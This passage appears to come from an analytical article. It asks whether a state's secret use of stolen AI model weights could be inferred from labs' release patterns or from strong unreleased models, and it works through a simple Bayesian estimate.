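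The closest parallel in AI would be a country whose laboratories had published freely and then all stopped at about the same time. If Chinese laboratories stopped, it would be conspicuous because they release so many open-weight models. But a state that steals a model can let its companies keep publishing their own models and papers while the stolen model runs elsewhere. Nobody will notice that it hasn't been released, because they weren't expecting a release.

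A single company's move away from open release would be weak evidence that a state is secretly using stolen weights, because companies change their release policies for commercial reasons. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models and that Meta, once a leading advocate of open ones, has wavered. Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after DeepSeek's success.

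Keeping a strong model private is also normal among leading developers. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that the "Model 2" it disclosed in August 2026 was one of them. OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

A strong unreleased model is weak evidence of theft. Suppose a laboratory with stolen weights would always have such a model, and a comparable laboratory without them would have one nine times out of ten. An analyst who had put the chance of theft at 5 per cent should then raise it only to about 5.5 per cent on learning of the model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 that China might well have very good models in private. If it does, China's own researchers could just as easily have built them.
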